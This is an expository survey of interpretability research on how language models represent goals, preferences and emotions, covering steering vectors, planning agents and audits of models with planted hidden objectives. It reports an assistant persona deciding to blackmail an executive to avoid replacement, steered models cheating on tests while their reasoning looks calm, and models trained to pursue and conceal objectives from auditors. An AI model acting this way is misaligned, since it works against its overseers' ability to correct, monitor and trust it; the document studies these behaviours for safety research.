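Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations that tracks the model's stance on a statement. They asked the model to support or oppose 175 statements on topics such as abortion, and took the direction along which its activations varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdict. Positions along it also correlated at 0.995 with those on a separately derived axis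 for whether statements about alphabetical order were true. They call the direction the *Valence-Assent Axis* because it covers both "good" and "true".

Steering along this axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its verdict. Its justification for the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet was that "i" comes before "h".

A vector for agreement would pass many of Gilg and colleagues' tests, since a model tends to agree to tasks it likes. The vector they found can't simply represent truth, because it scored harmful replies low under the default Assistant, and a harmful reply needn't contain anything false. A better test for telling agreement from preference would use remarks that the model accepts as true but would rather not make, such as an accurate but cruel comment about the user, which a vector for agreement should score high and a vector for preference should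 score low.

The steering results count against another possibility, that the vector tracks obedience to the persona prompt. When the researchers steered a harmless task upwards, the evil persona chose it, against its instructions. Steering also worked on the default Assistant, which had no persona prompt. When they steered the whole prompt upwards, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%, but the model at least once refused a task as beneath it.

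Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might still mark which task stands out in the prompt. In their steering experiments, the model had to say which task it would do, so the vector would have had the same effect whether it represented liking a task or marked the task for selection. The researchers could instead ask which task the model would *least* like to do. Steering toward a task should then make the model name it less often if the vector represents liking, and more often if it marks the task for selection.

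Some of the results look more like a change in perception. In one long prompt, a finance chief asks for help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Gemma normally points out the ethical problem, but positive steering over that passage stopped it from doing so. When the researchers applied negative steering over harmless versions of such prompts, Gemma reported nonexistent ethical problems 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage elsewhere.

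Dislike alone would not explain why the model found misconduct in the harmless passage. The steering may have changed what the model perceived in the passage, or the model may have started from a negative verdict and invented reasons for it, as Lu and colleagues' model did. In either case, the vector affects how Gemma describes things as well as what it chooses, so "good" and "cold" may not be as separate in the network as the ice cream example suggests.

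### Whose preference is it?

Gilg and colleagues compared the default Assistant with six prompted characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so if the Assistant's probe only tracked the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have correlated slightly negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The correlation was +0.24. For every pair of characters, a probe trained on one predicted the other's choices better than assuming that the two had the same preferences.

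A correlation of 0.24 is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The probes were also strongly biased towards the character they were trained on. When the researchers tested each of the six characters' probes on the other five characters, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training character's preferences, but at only 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing. A large part of a probe's output therefore seems to depend on the task whichever character Gemma plays, as a description would, while a smaller part changes with the character.

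The slacker, which wants whatever takes the least effort, illustrates the difference. Its probe predicted the slacker's choices more accurately than any other probe predicted its own character's choices, but it was the worst at predicting the choices of other characters. This is likely because effort is a fairly plain property of a task. The probe could do well by detecting how long or difficult a task looked, which would help little in predicting what the mathematician would choose.

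The preference seems to belong to whichever character is active, in that changing the character changes both the probes' readings and the model's choices. Animals' preferences also depend on their current state, as when a mouse wants water because it is thirsty. Some researchers think of all the characters as masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent were the Assistant, the probes' errors should have leaned towards the Assistant's preferences in particular, but they didn't.

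An overseer, however, may not know which character is active, especially if training has put it in the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model's probe partly transferred to characters created by further training, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the ordinary model's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. A new probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71, so its preferences were readable in a different direction, and an overseer who relied on the ordinary model's probe would have missed them.

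### Emotions in stories and in choices

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) started instead from descriptions of how characters feel. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues. Each resulting *emotion vector* therefore begins as a percept of what somebody in a text feels.

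The vectors also respond to situations. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" reading rose. The user expressed no fear, so the reading probably reflected the model's own assessment of the danger.

Sofroniew and colleagues then had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating. An activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with how strongly it activated "blissful" and at −0.74 with how strongly it activated "hostile". Steering with "blissful" over an activity's words raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them after the "blissful" steering and about 15% after the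 "hostile" steering.

So vectors derived from characters' emotions can change the model's own choices. But adding the "hostile" vector to the words "format data into tables" might make the activity seem hostile, so that the model misperceives the option while its preferences stay the same. The same ambiguity arises in the maze, where an edit could change either what the mouse wants or where it perceives the cheese.

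### The present speaker and the other speaker

To find out whether Claude represents its own emotions separately from a human's, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, assigning each an emotion independently. They computed vectors for each party's emotion during its own turns and during the other's turns. The vectors for the speaker's emotion closely matched whether the speaker was the human or the assistant. The vectors for the listener's emotion also matched each other, but they were nearly at right angles to the speaker's.

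Claude appears to have one set of emotion representations for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. Neither set is specific to Claude, since dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar vectors.

The researchers didn't find a convincing vector for a character's lasting mood either. The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotion and may return to tracking Claude's own at the end, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study.

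### Recognising desperation and acting on it

In one experiment, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair. In a similar scenario, where Kyle was about to restrict Alex, the "desperate" vector became active when the model read Kyle's plea to keep the affair secret. It was active again when the model, as Alex, reasoned about how little time it had left and decided to blackmail Kyle.

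Steering showed that the vector could influence the decision:

| Steering, at 5% of average activation size | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

In programming tasks whose tests the model couldn't pass honestly, changing the steering on the same desperation vector from strongest negative to strongest positive increased cheating from about 5% to 70%. Desperation seems to affect how far the model will go to get what it is already pursuing. It isn't itself a goal, because it doesn't specify an outcome.

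Anger is harder to classify. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. Sofroniew and colleagues think extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. The model's goal may also have changed from surviving to hurting Kyle.

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that these representations matter even if the model is simulating a character, because Claude does its work by playing the character of the Assistant, and what it represents about that character helps determine what it does. Anthropic's summary compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

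The evidence supports them on this point, since the same vector both represents desperation in others and influences the model's actions. A high reading during the user's turn describes the user or the situation, while during the model's own turn it also shapes what the model writes next. In the model's turn, then, the vector both describes and directs, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states.

The steering experiment doesn't fully separate these roles, because the researchers applied the vector throughout the evaluation. The vector may have made the emails seem more alarming to the model or changed how the model responded to them. Steering only while the model reads Kyle's emails, and separately only while it reasons as Alex, would help distinguish these effects.

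Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring deployed models for spikes in vectors such as "desperate". A monitor that ignored whose turn it was would raise an alarm whenever a user described being evicted. Restricting it to the model's own turns would help, but it could still raise a false alarm when the model was writing lines for a desperate character. Checking the model's written reasoning may not rule out real trouble, because in some runs steered towards "desperate", the model cheated while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

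## Can a network's search be found and pointed at a new goal?

If an AI system kept its goal in one identifiable place, developers could monitor that goal and also replace it with a different one. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed replacing the goal and called this retargeting the search. It can work only if the system stores what it pursues separately from what it knows and researchers can tell the two apart.

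Wentworth makes two assumptions. One is a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes as the expectation that an advanced AI will already contain internal references to things people care about. The other is that training will produce a general-purpose search process, one that can find ways to reach many different goals. Under this proposal, developers would find the system's own concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then find the search process and aim it at that concept.

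The system would have to work roughly like this:

plan = S(M, g)

M is the world model, which holds the system's percepts and its knowledge of how things work, g is the goal, and S is the search that turns M and g into a plan. Suppose a mouse's M records cheese in the left arm of a maze and water in the right, and g is "cheese". If developers overwrite g with the concept of water, taken from M, the mouse will use the same knowledge of the corridors to reach the water. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a summary of this research area, describes the part to replace as a component like a utility function.

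Training might instead produce a search that only finds cheese and takes no goal as an input, so there would be no slot to overwrite. Even if there is a slot, developers have to put the correct kind of state in it. If they copied in "the right arm" instead of "water", the mouse would go right even after the water had moved.

Wentworth claims that retargeting the search would completely solve *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a system to pursue the target its developers chose. The problem of choosing a good target, called *outer alignment*, would remain. He wouldn't trust retargeting with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects developers would have to build the target from several of the system's concepts and retarget the search repeatedly as it forms during training.

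### Is there a search to find?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that the systems we care about will contain such a search. He thought this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by weak arguments. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the skill would then be in whatever proposed those plans, and giving the comparison a new goal might not change what gets proposed.

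Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying every plan. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, scores each square that it could explore next by

f = d + h

where d is the number of moves it takes to reach the square and h is a *heuristic*, an estimate of the moves still needed. It explores the square with the lowest score first. One way to get a heuristic is to drop some of the problem's constraints. If the mouse could walk through walls, the moves still needed would depend only on the distance to the destination, and this estimate works for any destination. In *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth describes someone planning a shopping trip. They first look for a free slot in their calendar, because time is tight, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. They don't compare thousands of complete trips.

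Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a search for a single goal, and nothing in training requires its heuristics to be general. In the other, search is a subroutine that the rest of the system calls for each subgoal. Overwriting the goal each time search runs would break the second design, since a mouse that has to fetch a key before it can reach the water also needs to plan a route to the key. Wentworth had the second design in mind and would overwrite only the outermost goal, which the subgoals serve. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way, but still expected most systems to rely on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

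They also disagreed about people. Wentworth thinks someone with the right tools could retarget a human's search, since people already take on almost any task. One person he knows, for example, has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. But he concedes that most people act from habit most of the time. His example is good evidence that a mind can use the same knowledge for many aims, but not that the current aim is stored where someone else could overwrite it.

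### Heuristics that serve the old goal

Even a real search may work well for only one goal. Mark Xu, another commenter, gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with specialised methods for judging whether a position is likely to win. If a programmer retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but those methods would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

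The same can happen in a maze. Suppose the cheese is three moves to the left of the junction, the water is three moves to the right, and the mouse has learned a table of distances to the cheese. A researcher changes the goal to water but leaves the table unchanged. The first square on the left scores 1 + 2 = 3, and the first on the right scores 1 + 4 = 5. The search will explore all the way to the cheese before it explores any square on the way to the water.

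In a small maze this wastes little time, but Xu expects good heuristics to make a system many times faster. He compares sorting a list by random shuffling with quicksort, a standard algorithm. Shuffling ten cards until they are in order takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons. If specialised heuristics help that much, a retargeted system could perform far worse than one that still has heuristics for its own goal.

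One commenter replied that any system general enough to be dangerous must cope with tasks it wasn't trained on, so much of its skill should carry over to a new goal. It might pursue that goal inefficiently but well enough. Xu answered that efficiency matters even under moderate competition. Another commenter said that developers would gain a lot from finding the search and reading its target even if they couldn't change it, because they could retrain the system until the target was right. Reading the target is probably the more useful half of the proposal for an overseer, and the Stockfish example doesn't count against it.

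### Fuzzy targets and partial tools

A system learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. If the mouse's concept of cheese amounts to "something yellow", a search aimed at it will also pursue yellow blocks. Concepts also change as a system learns. "Cheese" might later split into "looks like cheese" and "is edible cheese", and the search could end up aimed at either one. Wentworth accepts that a target may break down if the system handles such changes badly. Developers could keep correcting the target during training, but then they would need a precise specification, and much of the proposal's appeal is that the system's own concept would serve as that specification.

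Shah's other objection was that retargeting gains little from imperfect tools. He compared it with *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A debater who could show only that its opponent's activations involved synthesising pathogens would still help the judge. Retargeting, by contrast, requires finding the search, the goal slot and the right concept, and editing them cleanly. Wentworth agreed that the main points in dispute were this objection and whether a search exists.

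A partial tool may also identify the wrong representation. Changing a single activation redirected the maze mouse, most likely by making the network perceive cheese where there was none. Someone who took that activation for the mouse's stored goal would probably have left the actual goal unchanged.

### A Sokoban agent's plans

The best evidence that trained networks can plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the rules. Its network has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each move, with each run called a tick.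 Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board.

They guessed that such an agent would plan square by square, and probed for two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- *Box push direction*: whether the agent will push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction it will next do so.

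Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct labels by letting the agent play and recording what it did. Linear probes predicted both concepts far better from the agent's activations than from the board, so their accuracy did not come only from likely moves that can be read off the board. Probes that used the 32 numbers at a single square did nearly as well as probes that used the surrounding three-by-three block, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

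To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans matched its later behaviour better as the ticks went by. In individual levels, the decoded routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the agent seemed to start on an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one, or assign a box to a different target. These examples are suggestive but hand-picked. The researchers found more systematic evidence in versions of the agent saved during training: the better a version's plans could be decoded, the more extra levels it solved when given time to think.

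### Making the agent take the long way

The probes could still have been reading a forecast that the agent didn't use. Bush and colleagues tested this by adding a probe's own direction for a value, such as "never" or "down", to the activations at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of 32 numbers at that square and w is the probe's weights for the value. The researchers designed two sets of levels, each with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent itself had to reach the part of the board with the boxes and targets, and in the other it had to push the last box to a target. The researchers wrote "never" on squares of the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, and they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

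| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success rates varied widely. Any strong disturbance on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The trained vectors did much better in every layer, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan changed to fit the edit.

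### Why a plan is neither a percept nor a goal

The "box push direction" of a square is part of the agent's plan for its own future actions, not a description of the current board. Two agents could see the same board and plan different routes without either being mistaken. A plan comes true largely because the agent carries it out. So it isn't a percept, although it depends on percepts and should change when a wall moves.

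The plan that Bush and colleagues edited isn't a goal either. In every successful run, the agent took a longer, worse route but still put all the boxes on targets. The researchers had specified only the first step of that route, and the network worked out the rest. Something other than the edited plan was evidently still steering the agent towards the targets. A new goal would have led to a different outcome, such as boxes in the corners.

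In the two-by-two test, a plan gives the same pattern as a command, because both change with the scene and the aim. But a plan reaches further ahead, so if an experimenter blocks the mouse's usual corridor some way beyond the next junction, the plan should change at once, even if the next move stays the same.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same type. They could read its plan without probes. Of the 96 channels in its memory, 59 record future movement, and they call these *path channels*. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Long-term channels hold moves for much later. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one of these channels stores the second crossing until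 the first is over.

Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and by 10.5% when they erased the 37 channels that aren't path channels. When they edited the path channels for boxes, the agent made the different move they had chosen 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe's directions. For the agent's own path, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using a probe's directions worked 20.7% of the time. They think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

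The plan grows in four stages:

1. Filters that respond to the picture activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other filters extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same filters spread these back along a path that runs into one, which erases its last few steps and lets another path take over.
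4. Where two paths compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers used this account to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of filters in four other networks they had trained separately.

The mechanism makes Bush and colleagues' edits harder to interpret. If obstacles and rejected routes both appear as negative activations in the path channels, the two may be the same state at that stage of the computation, and writing "never" on a square may have much the same effect as marking it as blocked.

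### Where is the Sokoban agent's goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network settles whether *mesa-optimisers* exist. A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others introduced the term for trained systems that themselves pursue goals through internal reasoning. As evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues cite the network's planning process and what they call a learned value function, because the path activations carry favourable and unfavourable information along each route. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk on the work, more cautiously calls it "sort of a value function".

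The planning is well established, but the study doesn't identify a goal slot. Eight channels hold percepts, mostly marking the targets, though some also mark the boxes or the agent. The network seems to pursue targets because its fixed weights start paths at anything it registers as a target. To redirect this agent, a researcher could make it register a false target, much as others did with cheese in the maze. Or they could alter the filters so that paths start at some other object, but it would be hard to say whether the network was now pursuing that object or misperceiving it as a target. Every training level had the same aim, so training didn't require the network to represent "this is a target" separately from "push a box here". *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* describes retargeting as infeasible in this environment, probably for this reason.

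The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training and usually takes the shorter of two routes, but it doesn't represent this preference as a state. Activations are no weaker on longer paths. The agent generally takes the shorter route because the network extends all paths at the same speed, so the shorter one connects box and target first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer path. Searching the activations for a dislike of long routes would not have revealed the preference.

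### Look-ahead in Leela, and what overrides it

Earlier evidence of planning came from chess. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero, normally combines a network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, on puzzles with one clearly best line of play. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the third move in the line would land (the player's second move, after the opponent's reply) had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice of first move.

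They also found a component that passes information from that square back to the square of the first move, and their probes could predict the third move. They did not test whether Leela does what they would call search, which is comparing different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies a lot with the position.

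Finding a planner in a system doesn't guarantee that the planner determines what the system does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each of Leela's layers into the part of the network that chooses moves, to see what it would have played at that point. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but the network finally played something else. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The look-ahead was working in them too. In one example, removing the single connection between the squares of the third and first moves cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

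In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was a sacrifice or led to one, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues found that later layers put more weight on safety. When they steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. But the steering must have done more than remove an override, because the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a more general set that no layer had solved before. Bolder play helps with puzzles in general because so many of them depend on a sacrifice.

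This caution doesn't seem to come from a belief that the sacrifice will fail. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it played. The training targets didn't favour the caution either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the right move. The caution is perhaps most like the rats' repeated turn, a habit that usually works and persists where it doesn't. Retargeting the search may therefore not change the agent's behaviour, because later layers can still substitute a familiar move.

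### Attempts to swap the objective

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that replaces the objective of a network already shown to plan. The closest attempt is *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?*, which tried to retarget a Craftax agent's search but succeeded only by copying in weights from retrained versions of the agent.

When the researcher copied in the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both. Retraining on the same task several times changed many of the same weights each time, and similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, shared more of the changed weights than dissimilar tasks did. So the weights seem to belong to particular pursuits. But the researcher found no common slot that could hold any goal, and the weights for each new pursuit had to come from an agent that had already practised it for 50 million steps.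 The post concludes that the agent has partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" but no retargetable long-term reasoning.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes an earlier project that tried to make a goal easier to isolate. It trained an agent on a 4-by-4 grid, in alternating phases that rewarded picking up either a blue key or a purple one. After some practice, the agent could switch keys within a phase far too short to learn either task from scratch. The author infers that a separable part of the network holds the goal, and hoped to edit that part so that the agent would collect a yellow key, which it had never learned to seek. The post reports only the training. The agent could also switch quickly if it kept its general skill at reaching keys and relearned a few links between colours and movement. Since the agent's input doesn't indicate which key is currently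 rewarded, its goal has to be in the weights.

The Craftax post suggests that agents built on language models may be easier to retarget, because their training text covers almost every goal a developer might want. They also take their task as an input. But in the grid-world study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, single-layer edits haven't yet redirected a model even to a different square.

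The coloured-border test suggested for the maze could be clearer in a Sokoban agent, because its plans are readable in the path channels. Researchers could train the agent with red and blue targets and a signal for which colour counts, then find the internal state that changes only with that signal and copy it from a "red" run into a "blue" one. If the plans then grew backwards from the red targets on every board, the researchers would have found a goal slot and changed its contents. Wentworth's proposal requires pointing the agent at a third object that it had never been rewarded for reaching, which would be harder.

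## Can the methods tell knowing about a goal from having it when the answer is known?

Nobody has a record of what an ordinary trained network pursues, so a method for finding its goal is hard to check. Researchers can instead train a network to have a particular goal and test whether the method finds it. Such a network is called a *model organism*. This is the closest thing they have to ground truth, but they know for certain only which training they gave the network and how it behaves afterwards. Training meant to plant a goal may produce a set of habits instead. To test whether a method can tell knowing about a goal from having it, they also need a second network with the same knowledge but without the goal.

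### A model that plays to its grader

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known example for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its planted goal was to get high scores from a *reward model*, a network that scores a language model's replies during reinforcement learning in place of human raters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same model, describes its two stages of training. The first stage trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

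Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. One prompt had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Another had it continue a third-person description of the assistant, which did so in 11.4%.

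The sparse autoencoder for that audit was trained partly on the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when AI agents later repeated the audit, they succeeded with an autoencoder of this kind and failed with one trained without the documents. The useful features were therefore probably about the documents' subject, the biases of reward models, and show that the model knew about those biases. These features were often active at the marker that opens the model's reply, before the model had written anything. That is some evidence that the model was using this knowledge, but a model that had read the study and only noticed that a recipe request was relevant to it might have the same activations.

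In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and examined the model with an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One feature was active wherever the model acted on a bias, for instance by adding needless decimals or recommending a film. It was also active where the documents mention the Oxford study or describe a bias. The researchers infer that the model connects exploiting the biases with what it learned about reward models. But because the feature is active in both cases, it can't separate knowing about a goal from having it, and the researchers don't report how it behaves in a copy trained only on the documents.

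### The facts-only control

Such a copy existed as an intermediate stage of the replication. An automated interrogator and the two prompts from the original audit each got it to talk about reward-model biases before it had any training to act on them. The researchers describe these answers as revealing the hidden objective. But at that stage the planted training had taught it only facts, so an auditor who treated the answers as proof of a goal could have raised a false alarm.

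The best evidence that the finished model pursued something came from its behaviour. In the replication, the model read about five biases that the researchers then tried to keep out of its later training. Direct preference optimisation made it exploit these held-back biases more often, as well as the trained ones. The model had apparently combined a learned aim with facts from elsewhere, which Abel and Ho consider the defining feature of a goal. Another copy was trained only to imitate the high-scoring replies. It exploited the trained biases more than the facts-only copy did but the held-back ones less, as if it had learned a list of habits. The researchers suggest a more ordinary explanation, that some of its training examples may have left a held-back bias unexploited.

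They also report a test with facts that were new to the model. The model read some news articles, one of which described a reward model's preference, such as one for bullet points. In other versions, the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. The Haiku model's extra tendency to follow the preference when it was the reward model's, rather than someone else's, grew by 11 percentage points during training. In Llama the growth was small and uncertain, so the replication may have planted a weaker version of the goal.

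A proper control would compare activations across four copies of one network. The first only reads the documents. The second also learns to exploit the biases, and the third reads the documents but learns to avoid pleasing reward models. The fourth learns from the same examples as the second without ever reading the documents. All four then receive the same request for an omelette recipe, and the researchers record a feature just before the reply begins. Ideally, the results would be:

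| What the feature marks | Facts only | Facts, then exploits | Facts, then avoids | Exploits without facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the biases | High | High | High | Low |
| Pursuit of the reward model's approval | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Plan to add chocolate | Low | High | Low | High |

The facts-only copy separates knowledge from the other two, and the fourth copy separates pursuit from a habit of adding chocolate. A feature might also be higher in the second copy than in the first only because training taught the model to recall the study when it was relevant. The third copy controls for this, because it must also recall the study to avoid what reward models like.

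The researchers would then switch the feature off in the second copy. If the feature marks pursuit, the model should stop exploiting the biases, including the held-back ones, but still answer questions about the Oxford study correctly. Switching it on in the facts-only copy should make that model start exploiting the biases without adding any knowledge. The replication would be convenient for this test because each stage of its training added a separate set of weight changes without altering the earlier ones, so removing the later sets restores the facts-only copy.

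One difficulty is that a model may start to act on facts it has only read. For *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 40,000 documents about the behaviour of a fictional AI system. This made Llama behave the same way when told that it was that system. The Oxford documents may carry less of this risk because they describe reward models instead of the model itself, but researchers would still have to measure how often the facts-only copy exploits the biases. They could also make the copy less likely to act on the facts, for example by attributing the biases to another company's reward models.

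### Benchmarks that score the name of the behaviour

AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it and half from example conversations. All of them were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI agent investigates each model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour.

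Agents succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which has the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Steering the models towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%, partly because steered models claimed to have faults they didn't have.

The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can tell a model that has a behaviour from one that only knows about it, because all 56 models display their planted behaviour. The results even suggest that some tools depend on such knowledge. The text-continuation tool succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on documents about their behaviour, but helped much less with those trained on example conversations. Among models with the weaker training against confession, tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models. They made little difference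 on the conversation-trained models, although these displayed their behaviours too.

In one successful case, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. Agents without extra tools identified it in 1 of 16 runs, and agents with a sparse autoencoder in 8. The autoencoder found features for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave an agent the topic. The agent then discovered the model's bias from its answers to questions about particular policies.

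In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one small set of additional weights on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that adding these weights to a model would make it describe what it had learned to do. The method reached 59% on AuditBench. The replicated reward-model pleaser described 16 of its 52 biases with the added weights, compared with 2 without them. But the model never said that it was trying to maximise a reward model's score, which was the goal that was supposed to connect those biases.

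The adapter's training may also blur the distinction. Some of the models used to train it never displayed the behaviour their labels described, but Shenoy and colleagues kept them because leaving them out made no clear difference. So the adapter learned to report "I do this" for models that had only been trained on examples of the behaviour. It also often reports behaviours from its own training set that the model doesn't have. Models secretly trained to answer harmful requests in code provide some evidence in its favour. The adapter reported that these models complied with harmful requests, but it didn't mention the code, whose name had appeared only in users' messages. Its reports may therefore follow what a model learned to do more closely than what the model read.

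### Activations in words

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model trained to play Taboo, in which it must lead the user to a secret word without saying it. The oracle names both the word and the goal of the game. Across 20 such models, it recovered the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations.

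In other tests, an oracle had to name the user's gender, which the model had inferred, or a hidden instruction that the model was following. Both kinds of answer were scored only on whether they were correct, so the oracle didn't have to say whether it was reporting a fact about the user or an instruction that guided the model's behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad advice, such as risky financial tips. A score of 2 out of 5 counts as success, and an oracle can reach it by identifying the subject of the training. The oracle might well give the same answer for a model that had learned to spot risky tips and warn people about them.

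The oracles' answers also vary in quality. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can fail to detect particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a goal is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't have one.

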